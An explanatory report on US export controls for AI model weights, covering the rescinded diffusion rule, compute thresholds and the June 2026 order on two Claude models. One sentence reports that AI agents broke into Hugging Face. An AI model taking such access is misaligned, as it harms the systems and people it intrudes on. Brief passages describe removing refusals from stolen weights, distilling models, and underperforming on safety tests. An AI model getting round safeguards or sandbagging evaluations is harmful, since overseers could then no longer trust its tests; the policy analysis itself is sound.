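# Export controls on AI model weights and security conditions for hosting them abroad

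## What counts as exporting an AI model?

Export controls on AI model weights require a company to get the government's permission before it sends the weights, the learned numbers inside a model, to another country or gives them to a foreign person at home. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that regulates exports of civilian goods with military uses, writes and enforces these controls. In January 2025, BIS published the AI diffusion rule, which placed worldwide controls on the weights of the most advanced privately held models. It announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026 without ever having enforced it. In June 2026, before the formal rescission, the Commerce Department used a different power to order the developer Anthropic, by letter, to deny foreign nationals access to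 two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Both measures depend on what it means to export a model. That depends on what a model physically is, and on legal definitions that BIS wrote with blueprints, machinery and ordinary software in mind.

### Weights

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on the user's input and returns text, images or analysis. Programmers design the arrangement of these operations, called the architecture, and write it as code. The program's output is meaningless until the developer trains it. During training, an algorithm runs huge quantities of data through the program, scores the output, and adjusts the weights, which are the numbers that set how heavily each operation counts. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 order, explains in a footnote that the weights and architecture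 together make up the entire working model.

Making good weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the diffusion rule, but copying them takes only an ordinary computer and a network connection. Architectures are often public or easy enough to reconstruct, so the weights are the part a competitor or foreign government lacks. The research organization RAND calls them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work, because a thief who has them can use the model directly, without repeating the investment in data, algorithms and computing.

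Whoever holds the weights is also beyond the developer's supervision. Developers of the leading models build in safeguards so that a chatbot will refuse, for example, to help make a nerve agent. A customer who uses the model over the internet has to get past those safeguards, and the developer can close the account of anyone who keeps trying. Someone with the weights can run the model on their own machines, without outside filters or account bans, and can train it further until it stops refusing.

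Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These are called open-weight models. Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights private and sell access instead. The diffusion rule covered only closed-weight models.

### The machinery of export law

The legal foundation is the Export Control Reform Act, which became law on August 13, 2018. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* notes that one of the act's purposes was to give permanent statutory authority to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) describes a system in which different laws cover different goods, from weapons to nuclear materials. The EAR mainly cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress,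 only the Commerce Department investigates and punishes violations of the EAR.

If a bank in India wants to use a closed model from a developer in California, the developer's lawyers would first check whether the model's weights are "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover every item located in the United States, every US-origin item wherever it is, and some foreign-made items produced with US technology. They exclude published technology and software, including files posted on a public website with no restriction on redistribution. The developer might therefore need a license to give its weights to the bank, but the weights would no longer be subject to the EAR if the developer published them for anyone to download and share.

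Being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean that the developer needs a license. To determine whether one is needed, lawyers check the Commerce Control List, which gives each entry a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The diffusion rule created ECCN 4E091 (4 for computers, E for technology) for the closed weights of models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The November 2026 rescission deleted 4E091, so weights no longer have their own entry. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list fall into a residual class, EAR99, and can usually be exported without a license unless the destination, buyer or intended use is restricted.

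For a listed item, the entry and the destination together determine whether the exporter needs a license. BIS may also have written a license exception, which lets the exporter skip the application if it meets stated conditions. Without one, the developer applies, and BIS reviews the application under a policy it has announced in advance. That policy may be a presumption of approval, which holds unless BIS finds a problem; a presumption of denial, which the applicant must overcome; or case-by-case review. BIS can change a product's review policy without changing the control itself, as its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did for some chip sales to China and Macau. BIS can also act without using the list, by notifying a single company, in writing and in confidence, that a particular export now needs a license. Lawyers call this notice an "is-informed"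 letter, and the June 2026 order was one.

An export doesn't have to be a sale. Sending an item out of the United States "in any manner" is enough, so the California developer exports its weights when it copies them to its own server in Mumbai, even if nobody else ever owns or opens the file. If the bank then forwards a copy to its branch in Singapore, that is a reexport, and American law still applies. If it passes a copy to another Indian firm, the change of user counts as an in-country transfer, which can also need a license.

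When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, known as a "deemed export". "Release" means letting the person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology, or exchanging the technology in speech or writing. Giving someone a password that leads to a release requires the same authorization as the release itself. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology. On that reading, if a company lets an engineer from India who works in California on a temporary visa open the weights file, that counts as an export to India. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons. The diffusion rule would have burdened AI laboratories, which employ many foreign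 engineers, if BIS had not exempted the staff of companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries.

US law can also apply to a model that no American made. Suppose the bank instead trains its own model in Mumbai, using Indian staff, data and premises but chips made with US technology. A foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to certain foreign goods made with US technology, or made in a plant whose essential equipment is a product of that technology. In the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied this to weights by treating the data center as the plant and its chips and servers as the equipment. Moving a sufficiently large model would have required US permission if it had been trained on controlled chips, anywhere in the world. Now that the list entry is gone, this provision no longer covers any models, though BIS has kept the equivalent rule for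 chips.

The strictest controls apply to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The group contains Russia and China, including Hong Kong, and BIS usually adds Macau by name. For advanced chips, and for weights under the diffusion rule, the restrictions also apply to companies whose parent is based in one of these countries, such as an Indian subsidiary of a Chinese company.

### Five ways to get a model's abilities

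The bank wants to use what the model can do, and a rival state might too, but neither necessarily needs a copy of the weights. Of the five ways to get that access, only licensing a copy and stealing one always give someone else the American developer's weights.

With a licensed copy, the developer installs the weights on a server in the bank's building, which is clearly an export. The bank can then run the model with no connection to California, and the developer relies on the contract and the bank's security staff.

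An intruder who steals the weights gets the same file but isn't bound by any contract. A state's hackers might take it from California or from the server in Mumbai, then send copies anywhere. Thieves don't apply for export licenses, so export law can only help beforehand, by limiting where copies are stored and setting how well their holders must secure them.

Most customers use closed models through paid access over the internet. The customer sends a question, the model runs on the developer's machines, and the customer gets an answer without ever seeing the weights. Whether giving a foreign user this kind of access counts as exporting the model is disputed, and the June 2026 order depended on that question. If the machines are in the United States, no weights cross a border. But the developer may prefer to serve Indian customers from a data center in India, and then the weights are sent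 abroad, although the customer's experience is the same. Encryption only partly avoids this problem. Under the EAR, sending or storing unclassified technology that stays encrypted from end to end is not an export if it meets some further conditions. This exclusion could cover a backup copy abroad, but not a model that is answering questions, because the machine running it has to decrypt the weights.

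In distillation, a group of users pays for access to a model, sends it an enormous number of questions, and trains a second model on the answers. The second model gains some of the first one's abilities without any transfer of weights, and each question can look like ordinary commercial use. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models this way.

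The last route is for a customer to rent chips and train its own model. The developer in California plays no part, and the only weights involved are the customer's, but they may still cross a border. The diffusion rule warned American cloud companies that when they train a very large model for the local subsidiary of a foreign firm, the finished weights may well be sent to the parent, and that the cloud company could then share responsibility for an unlicensed export. Renting chips abroad avoids that problem, and for years it let Chinese companies use hardware they could not import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also rescinded the diffusion rule, restricts this practice by controlling the chips, not the weights. Exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know that the data center receiving them will supply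 significant computing power to companies with headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is about 2,500 of the slowest chips that the main control on AI chips covers on speed alone, and far fewer of the fast ones.

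### The government's reasons, and the cost it admitted

In the preamble to the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained why it was controlling weights. It drew on a 2024 assessment by the Director of National Intelligence, who expected AI to support military and intelligence work, help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, strengthen cyberattacks and make mass surveillance easier. BIS considered weights different because a single loss could be permanent. A terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights might keep all of the model's abilities for good, and nobody could reliably stop copies from spreading. BIS saw some risk of theft or diversion in any export, even to an approved company in an allied country with strong controls.

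BIS expected foreign developers to keep producing stronger models, so it controlled only the most advanced ones and did not claim that it could keep such abilities from rivals forever. It hoped to gain time to study each generation of models and prepare defenses before the weights spread. The plan depended on two conditions. Rivals had to lack the thousands of chips needed to train an equivalent model, so BIS tightened its chip controls in the same rule. The developers' safeguards also had to hold, because BIS placed no new restrictions on use over the internet. The preamble discusses chips much more than safeguards, which distillation bypasses.

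BIS weighed these reasons against the drawbacks of restricting exports. It wrote that the world could not get the full economic and social benefit of advanced AI unless approved organizations outside the United States could obtain large numbers of chips or the models themselves, and that foreign firms might find good uses that American firms would miss. BIS also thought that American developers might need to build large computing clusters abroad, and store their models there, to serve foreign customers well. The 2018 Act counts technological leadership as a national security interest in its own right, so by the government's own reasoning, keeping every copy at home would have meant losing some security as well as some sales.

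## Which weights did the January 2025 rule control, and where could they go?

BIS tried to allow foreign hosting without losing control of the strongest models. The January 2025 rule controlled only the weights of very large closed models. It required a license to send those weights to any country, but waived the requirement for companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries. An American developer could have kept a copy of its best model in Abu Dhabi if the data center was secure enough. An Emirati company would have needed a license to keep its own copy in the same data center, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

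The diffusion rule has a preamble, in which BIS explains what it is doing and why, and operative text, which amends the regulations and binds exporters. The two conflict on several points about weights, and where they do, the operative text governs. BIS dropped the rule before anyone had to comply, so it never had to resolve the conflicts.

### Counting to 10^26

The new control-list entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the "parameters" (for practical purposes, the weights) of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication.

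The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the amount of computation in training as a proxy for a model's capability. For a given architecture, more training computation generally produces a better model. Developers budget for that computation before they start, so they would have known in advance whether a model would cross the threshold. BIS did not set the threshold below 10^26 operations because the weights of smaller models were already stored on servers around the world, and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts expected the generation of models above the threshold to make it significantly easier to threaten national security.

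Developers had to count the operations in the main training run and all later training, including fine-tuning, a shorter round that adapts a model to particular tasks. They could leave out collecting and preparing the data. BIS gave the example of a model with a single layer of N weights. Passing one item of data (for a language model, a word or part of one) through it takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. Working backwards to find how each weight should change takes another 4N. Each item therefore takes 6N operations, and a dataset of D items takes 6ND. By this count, a model with a trillion weights, all used for every item, would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion items.

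Developers often train one model on text that another model wrote. Without a rule for this, a company could have put most of its computation into a large model, used that model to teach a smaller one, and counted only the smaller model's training. BIS therefore required that if more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer add the operations used to generate that data. If the model that generated the data was closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it.

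Suppose a developer spends 3 × 10^25 operations training a small model, and a fifth of that training uses private text from a closed model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. The small model's count is at least 1.1 × 10^26, so the entry covers it, even though its own training used less than a third of the threshold. When several closed models supplied the data, the developer added only the operations used to train the largest one and did not have to count any operation twice.

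### Published models raise the line

The entry did not cover published weights. When BIS wrote the rule, it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the exclusion exempted no known model at the time. BIS also judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for now. Small research groups use them to study safety, small firms use them to build products such as translation apps, and governments can examine them for dangers. BIS said it would keep monitoring the risks. It also said that its conditions for approved data centers did not prevent a company from deliberately publishing weights.

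BIS also excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model. Matching meant scoring as well on a combination of widely used benchmarks, and the operation count was based on the most efficient published training methods. For example, if the best published model would have taken 3 × 10^26 operations to match, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 was not controlled under the entry. BIS added that this count should not fall as training methods improved. Otherwise, better methods could have reduced the operations needed to match the published model and brought excluded models back under control.

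As ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* pointed out, the threshold could therefore rise as developers published stronger models. Because it made no difference who the developers were, a Chinese company that published a strong enough model would have lifted the controls on the weights of American closed models trained with less computation.

The preamble describes the exclusion differently, as covering closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". That fits BIS's reasoning that nobody has much reason to steal a closed model if they can download a better one. But the operative text compares training operations, so the two tests can give different results. BIS noted in the preamble that closed developers have private methods that get more ability out of the same computation, so a closed model below the matching figure might be stronger than any published model, yet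 the entry would not have covered it. The entry would also have controlled a closed model above the figure even if its training had gone badly and a published model outperformed it.

A developer could not declare its model excluded based on its own benchmarks alone. It could rely on any published guidance from BIS, or on any published technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute (a Commerce Department body that evaluated advanced models) and the Department of Energy. If there were none, it had to ask BIS for a formal classification.

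The last exclusion concerned companies that train a published model further and keep the result private. BIS allowed this up to a limit, but the rule gives two versions of it. The preamble has 2 × 10^25 additional operations or 25 percent of the matching figure, whichever is higher, while the operative text has 2.5 × 10^25 or 25 percent. Perkins Coie and ArentFox Schiff both reported 2.5 × 10^25, which also makes more arithmetical sense because it is exactly a quarter of 10^26.

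Suppose a company starts from a published model that took 8 × 10^25 operations, which is also the matching figure, and adds 2.2 × 10^25 of its own, for a total just over 10^26. The company has exceeded its allowance under the preamble but not under the operative text. This discrepancy would have stopped mattering once the matching figure reached 10^26, because a quarter of it would then have been at least 2.5 × 10^25. In January 2025 the matching figure was still some way below 10^26.

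### A license for every country

Companies needed a license to export controlled weights to any country, including Canada, or to transfer them to another company within the same foreign country. BIS blocked the license exception that exporters commonly use to send sensitive technology to close allies. The only exception it offered was a new one, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA).

AIA depended on a list of countries where BIS judged that the government had taken steps against diversion and that firms were likely to put advanced AI to good use. Besides the United States, the countries were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The list left out NATO members such as Poland and Portugal, as well as Israel, Switzerland and Singapore.

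Anyone who could not use AIA had to apply, and BIS described its policy on applications in three incompatible ways. At one point in the preamble it wrote that it would presume denial for every application involving these weights, and a client alert on LexBlog passed that version on to readers. A page later, BIS presumed denial for destinations outside the listed countries and approval for destinations inside them. The operative text ignores the destination. It has a presumption of denial for end users whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are outside the listed countries, and no presumption for anyone else. (The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain of ownership.)

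These differences could have changed the outcome of license applications. An American company asking to keep its weights in Shanghai would have faced a presumption of denial under both of the preamble's versions but not under the operative text, though BIS could still have refused. The preamble's destination test would have favored an Emirati company that wanted to keep a copy in Frankfurt, but the operative text would have counted against it.

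### The exception for companies from listed countries

AIA mattered more than the licensing policy, because most of the companies likely to hold such weights could use it. The general permission in section 740.27 to send items to companies in the listed countries covered only chips and the software and technology that go with them. Weights were covered separately by paragraph (a)(3), which let a developer send controlled weights to a company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a listed country. The recipient could not be located in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and the weights had to be stored in a facility that met standards for general security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting.

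The preamble mostly suggests that the security conditions did not apply inside the listed countries. BIS wrote that it would impose security conditions on storage "in destinations that pose heightened risks of diversion", and it described the AIA exception as two permissions, one for companies located in listed countries and another for those countries' companies operating elsewhere. Yet in a different passage BIS wrote that exporters could not use the exception at all unless the end user had put the security measures in place.

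The rule's operative text was stricter than most of its preamble. Only paragraph (a)(3) allowed anyone to send weights under the exception, and it had no lighter terms for listed countries, so a data center in Tokyo had to meet the same standards as one in Abu Dhabi.

The stricter reading is better because nobody can point to a paragraph that grants a broader permission to send weights to listed countries. The broader reading has some support. The paragraph is headed "Additional authorization" and its opening sentence includes the word "also", which suggests that BIS had already permitted this in another provision, though the word may be left over from an earlier draft. The storage rule for approved data centers applies the three sets of standards only to facilities outside the listed countries.

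Companies had until January 15, 2026 to meet the three sets of standards, eight months after the compliance date for the rest of the rule. Apart from security, AIA required little of a developer moving weights. For large chip orders, the seller had to get a signed certification from the buyer and send it to BIS. Section 740.27 has no such requirement for weights, and it does not require developers to notify BIS before or after a transfer. Developers had to keep records of what they did under the exception, and BIS could ask to see them, but BIS would not automatically have known how many copies were abroad or where they were.

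### Models that no American trained

BIS extended the entry to weights trained outside the United States through the new foreign direct product rule in § 734.9(l), which treated them as the product of the data center and its chips. The chips could be American or come from a foreign factory that used certain US technology, so advanced AI chips made in Taiwan counted. The rule applied regardless of who owned the data center, who wrote the code or where the weights were going.

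BIS thought nobody could train a model of that size without advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers were using chips made directly with US technology, so it expected the rule to reach most models above the threshold. The weights would have stayed subject to US law even if a developer trained a model on controlled chips, then finished it on chips that US law did not cover or compressed it by storing each weight less precisely, and argued that the result was a new product.

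Section 734.9(l) also apparently cites the wrong review policy, the one for chip license applications instead of the one for weights. For most countries outside the list, the chip policy was to presume approval up to a national quota of computing power, which makes no sense for weights because they are a file of numbers. According to the preamble, the review policy is the same one that applied to American weights, which is presumably what BIS meant.

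The rule did not prevent a foreign company from training a large model, but other provisions dealt with that. Buyers who received chips under AIA had to promise that, without permission from BIS, they would not rent them out to train models above the threshold for companies from outside the listed countries. Without that promise, a company that could not get a copy of an American model might have rented chips in France or Japan and trained its own.

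### Foreign staff

In § 742.6(a)(13), BIS exempted "permanent regular employees" of companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, were in a listed country, so that laboratories would not need a license for every foreign engineer who worked with the weights. The exemption applied regardless of nationality, so it covered a Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American laboratory.

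The preamble uses the word "persons" where the operative text has permanent regular employees, which makes the exemption sound broader. Whether it covered any visiting researchers, interns and contractors who worked with the weights depended on a definition elsewhere in the regulations. The exemption also lifted only the worldwide license requirement. BIS placed a separate anti-terrorism control on weights going to Iran, Syria and North Korea, so citizens of those countries could still have needed a license.

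The exemption also depended on where the employer was based. A company headquartered in India or the United Arab Emirates did not get it, even for staff working in the United States, unless its ultimate parent was in a listed country.

### Four cases

An American developer that wants to copy its weights to its own servers in Japan needs a license, as it would for any other country. It can use License Exception AIA instead because it is American, Japan is not a country of concern, and nobody else receives the weights. Under the operative text, it has to bring the data center up to the three sets of standards by January 2026. If it doesn't, it has to apply for a license. Its chances are good because the preamble has a presumption of approval for Japan, and the operative text has no presumption against an American company. Once the weights are in Japan, customers can use the model over the internet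 without further permission under the rule. If the developer wants to give a Japanese customer its own copy, the customer also has to be eligible for AIA and store the copy in a facility that meets the same standards.

**The same developer on an American cloud company's servers in Abu Dhabi.** The United Arab Emirates is not on the list, but the developer and the cloud company are both American, and the country is not under an arms embargo. The weights can therefore go there without a license if the data center meets the three sets of standards. An Indian technician on the cloud company's permanent staff can also work on them under the exemption for employees.

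The location does matter if the data center doesn't meet the security conditions. The developer then has to apply for a license, and under the preamble's version of the rule, which is based on destination, BIS presumes denial because the weights are going to the Emirates. Under the operative text, there is no such presumption because the companies are American.

The case also becomes harder if an Emirati company runs the servers. Section 740.27 depends on who is "obtaining" the weights but doesn't define the word, so the developer could argue that it was only renting machines and had never handed anything over. BIS had a clearer rule for data centers it had approved to receive chips. Outside the listed countries, controlled weights could be stored only in facilities that a company from a listed country owned or operated. An Emirati company could therefore own the data center if an American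 company operated it.

An Emirati company that wanted its own copy of controlled weights could not use AIA, however good its security was, because of where it was headquartered. Its American supplier had to apply for a license, which BIS reviewed under a presumption of denial. BIS wrote that it needed to check each applicant for diversion risk and adequate security, so in principle a strong application could succeed. BIS could also approve a company in the Emirates as a validated end user and let it import large numbers of chips, but the conditions still barred it from keeping controlled weights in data centers that only it owned and operated. It also could not train a model above the threshold in the Emirates without separate permission.

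The company might try setting up a subsidiary headquartered in Tokyo. Under paragraph (a)(3), a recipient qualifies if its headquarters *or* its ultimate parent's headquarters are in a listed country, so on a literal reading the subsidiary qualifies. The preamble, however, excludes any company with an ultimate parent outside the listed countries. BIS most likely intended the exclusion and wrote "or" carelessly, but a lawyer could have argued for the literal reading.

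Without a license, the Emirati company could still have used the American model over the internet, downloaded a published model and trained it further within the allowance, or bought the weights of a closed model below the matching figure. The Indian bank that wanted a copy of a Californian model would have been in the same position.

Suppose a French laboratory uses US-controlled chips in France to train a model above the threshold, with French staff and money, and keeps the weights secret. The chips make the weights subject to US law, but while the weights stay on the laboratory's own machines in France, it has not exported or transferred anything and needs no license. It can also let its permanent foreign staff work on them.

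The obligations begin when the weights move. If the laboratory copies them to its own servers in Spain, that is a reexport, and it has to rely on AIA and meet the security standards. The same is true if it licenses a copy to another French company, because a change of user within a country also needs permission. If it wants to license a copy to a bank in Brazil, AIA does not apply. The French laboratory then has to ask the US government for a license, and BIS presumes denial unless one reads the mistaken reference to the chip policy literally. The laboratory could avoid all of this by publishing the weights, after which the bank could download them for free.

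## Would a training-compute threshold have caught the models that matter?

A training-compute threshold would probably have caught only some of the models that matter. The January 2025 control on weights depended entirely on the number of operations used in training, and by 2026 Anthropic was releasing leading models that fell below the 10^26 threshold.

In the preamble to the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called training computation "a reasonable proxy" for performance. The researchers whose work it relied on also linked performance to the number of weights in a model and the amount of training data, but disagreed about which of those two to increase. BIS found general agreement only about the effect of training computation when the architecture is fixed.

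That condition is the weak point, because developers constantly change their architectures, data and training methods. BIS wrote that better measures of capability might become available and that it would consider them if they did. Until then, a threshold based on the number of operations could be applied without testing any models.

### Strong models below the line

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan as saying that many of them used "considerably less" and adds that the count includes training after the main run.

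"Most" allows for exceptions, and these may be the models that worried the government. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to the post that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which the Commerce Department restricted in June 2026, could have used more than 10^26 operations without contradicting Anthropic's statement. Nesov supposed 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5 and guessed that methods introduced in 2026 had roughly tripled what developers get from each operation. On those numbers, the threshold would have covered Fable 5, but a developer using the newer methods could have built an equally capable model with about 10^26. These are an outsider's estimates, and Nesov had previously overestimated the computation used to train other Claude models.

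BIS would also have counted training operations differently from Anthropic in some cases. Its rule on training text written by another closed model could have added that model's operations to the total, which might have put a few of the models that Anthropic places below 10^26 above that threshold. Anthropic hasn't published enough to tell.

Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, drew the regulatory conclusion himself. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish's view that a line at 10^26 alone can miss capable models. McCandlish said that relying on this line had already left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation. (In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.)

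### How quickly 10^26 goes out of date

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates how fast developers reduce the training compute needed to reach a given capability. It uses 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks (standard tests) to fit one capability number to each of 179 models, which makes it possible to compare models that nobody had run on the same test.

They then looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models in a family share data and methods but differ in size, so comparing them shows the effect of computation alone. Capability rose by 0.168 for each increase of one in the natural logarithm of the operation count. Among leading models generally, capability rose by about 0.297 a year with computation held fixed. The number of operations needed to reach the same capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

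If the training compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, a developer could match a 10^26 model of January 2025 with 1.7 × 10^25 operations a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. The factor of six is very uncertain. Estimates for the three families ranged from no saving to fiftyfold, and Ho and colleagues got ninefold when they followed the models with the most efficient methods instead of the highest capability.

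| Yearly saving | Operations needed to match it in January 2026 | Operations needed in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| None (bottom of the range) | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Sixfold (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Ninefold (most efficient methods) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Fiftyfold (top of the range) | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

Anthropic's disclosure makes the first row hard to believe. The second year's figures may still be too low. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's made-up example, one technique makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Ho and colleagues assumed the same saving at every size because they lacked the data to check. If methods save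 less in smaller runs, a developer who has already cut a run to 10^25 operations will find the next cut harder.

BIS had a reasonable answer to part of this problem, because it wanted only to delay the spread of the newest abilities. Once an American developer can match last year's best model with a sixth of the training operations, some foreign developers probably can too, so requiring a license to export the American model protects very little.

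The same arithmetic also lets stronger models fall below the threshold, and there the rule has no such defense. If methods become 36 times as efficient in two years, a run just under 10^26 operations produces a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10^27 two years earlier. BIS had expected leading developers to keep increasing the scale of their models by several multiples a year, in which case a fixed threshold would have kept covering the newest and strongest models. But Anthropic reached new abilities without always crossing it.

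### The open-model exclusion could only raise the line

The rule's only adjustable part was its exclusion for closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. If that figure had reached 3 × 10^26, a company with private methods three times as efficient as the published ones could have used 2.9 × 10^26 operations to train a model that a competitor using published methods would need almost 9 × 10^26 to match, and exported it freely.

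Open models could also have improved a great deal without raising the threshold. If their developers had relied on better methods and kept training compute around 6 × 10^25 operations, the matching figure would have remained below 10^26 and the exclusion would not have released any more closed models from control.

Algorithmic progress was pushing the training compute of the models of concern below 10^26 operations, but no provision allowed the threshold to drop below that level, so BIS would have had to amend the rule.

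### A lower number, or a different one

The obvious amendment is a lower threshold. Anthropic called 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's bill on frontier AI developers, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for the models of large developers, IT之家 reported. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 could be matched with about 8 × 10^24 by June 2026, so the proposal would roughly restore the threshold's original reach. McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

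An export threshold of 10^25 would cover the smaller models that BIS had left uncontrolled because they were already available abroad. If BIS kept the open-model exclusion, much of the change would have no effect. With a matching figure of 5 × 10^25, every closed model between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 would still be exempt. The new threshold would also become outdated as the old one did, and at the sixfold rate it would be ten times too high after about 15 months.

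Developers can manipulate any count of operations to some extent. BIS applied its 10 percent threshold for text from other models to each model separately, so a developer could have taken 8 percent of its training text from each of six closed models without adding any of their operations to its count. Developers also keep their counts secret for competitive reasons, and outsiders had been overestimating Anthropic's counts, so BIS would have relied heavily on developers' own figures. The count also leaves out the computation a finished model uses while it works on an answer, although Ho and colleagues note that benchmark scores often depend on it.

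Another possible threshold measure is pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories use it to set common limits for pacing their own work. He wasn't writing about exports, but loss would have one clear advantage over operation counts in an export threshold, because better pretraining methods lower the loss even when the operation count stays the same.

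Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal but objected to using loss as the limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. In Radar Digital's account, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A company under a loss limit could do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns might bring safety problems of its own. Companies also calculate loss on different data, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The BIS count was sounder in that it included later training.

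### Testing for the danger itself

BIS could instead have tested directly for the abilities it feared, such as helping a non-expert build a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a trial in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates measures how much the model helps. Some developers already specify in advance which abilities they would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. A control based on abilities wouldn't go out of date as training becomes cheaper, and it wouldn't restrict a large but harmless model.

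A threshold based on capability would give developers less certainty. They would learn whether they needed a license only after they had paid for the training, and the answer would depend on how well somebody ran the tests. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned in a call for proposals that capability evaluations were not on track for the role that policymakers expected of them. The problem seems to have grown since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the testing organization METR, reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. The most important point for licensing comes from the LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, which argues that a test can no longer show that a particular model is safe once every strong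 model passes it.

A company could also get a low score by putting little effort into the test. Results vary with the instructions given to the model, the software around it and the computing time allowed. The company could also test the version customers use, which refuses dangerous requests, although a thief with the weights could train the refusals away. An export test would have to be done on a model without its safeguards, preferably by an outside tester.

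General benchmarks are easier to run, and the diffusion rule already relied on them for the open-model comparison, but they are a poor guide to specific dangers. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test that uses images. A model with ordinary average scores could still be exceptional at finding security flaws. The average also depends on which tests are included. In the method Ho and colleagues used, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight.

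Kaplan would place independent evaluators inside the laboratories and combine several measures, including tests of the finished model, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building new systems. For exports, a sensible version might use a low training-compute threshold only to decide which models a developer must test, and let the test results decide which need a license. A developer could still evade the threshold, but evading both the threshold and the tests would be harder.

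### Naming models, and the 0Y521 category

In June 2026, Commerce instead named two models in a letter to their developer. Naming models avoids the need for a proxy such as training compute, and officials can act within days of learning something new about a model. But they have to learn it first, and other developers get no guidance on what would prompt a letter to them. Unless the letter is drafted broadly, the company can also avoid the restrictions by releasing a successor or training a smaller model on the named model's outputs.

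Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the letter, suggests a more public alternative. Once officials have identified the technical features the worrying models share, BIS could publish a control in the 0Y521 series, a holding category for items it wants to control before settling on a permanent entry. The Y stands for the type of item, so technology goes under 0E521. A classification in the series ordinarily lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry.

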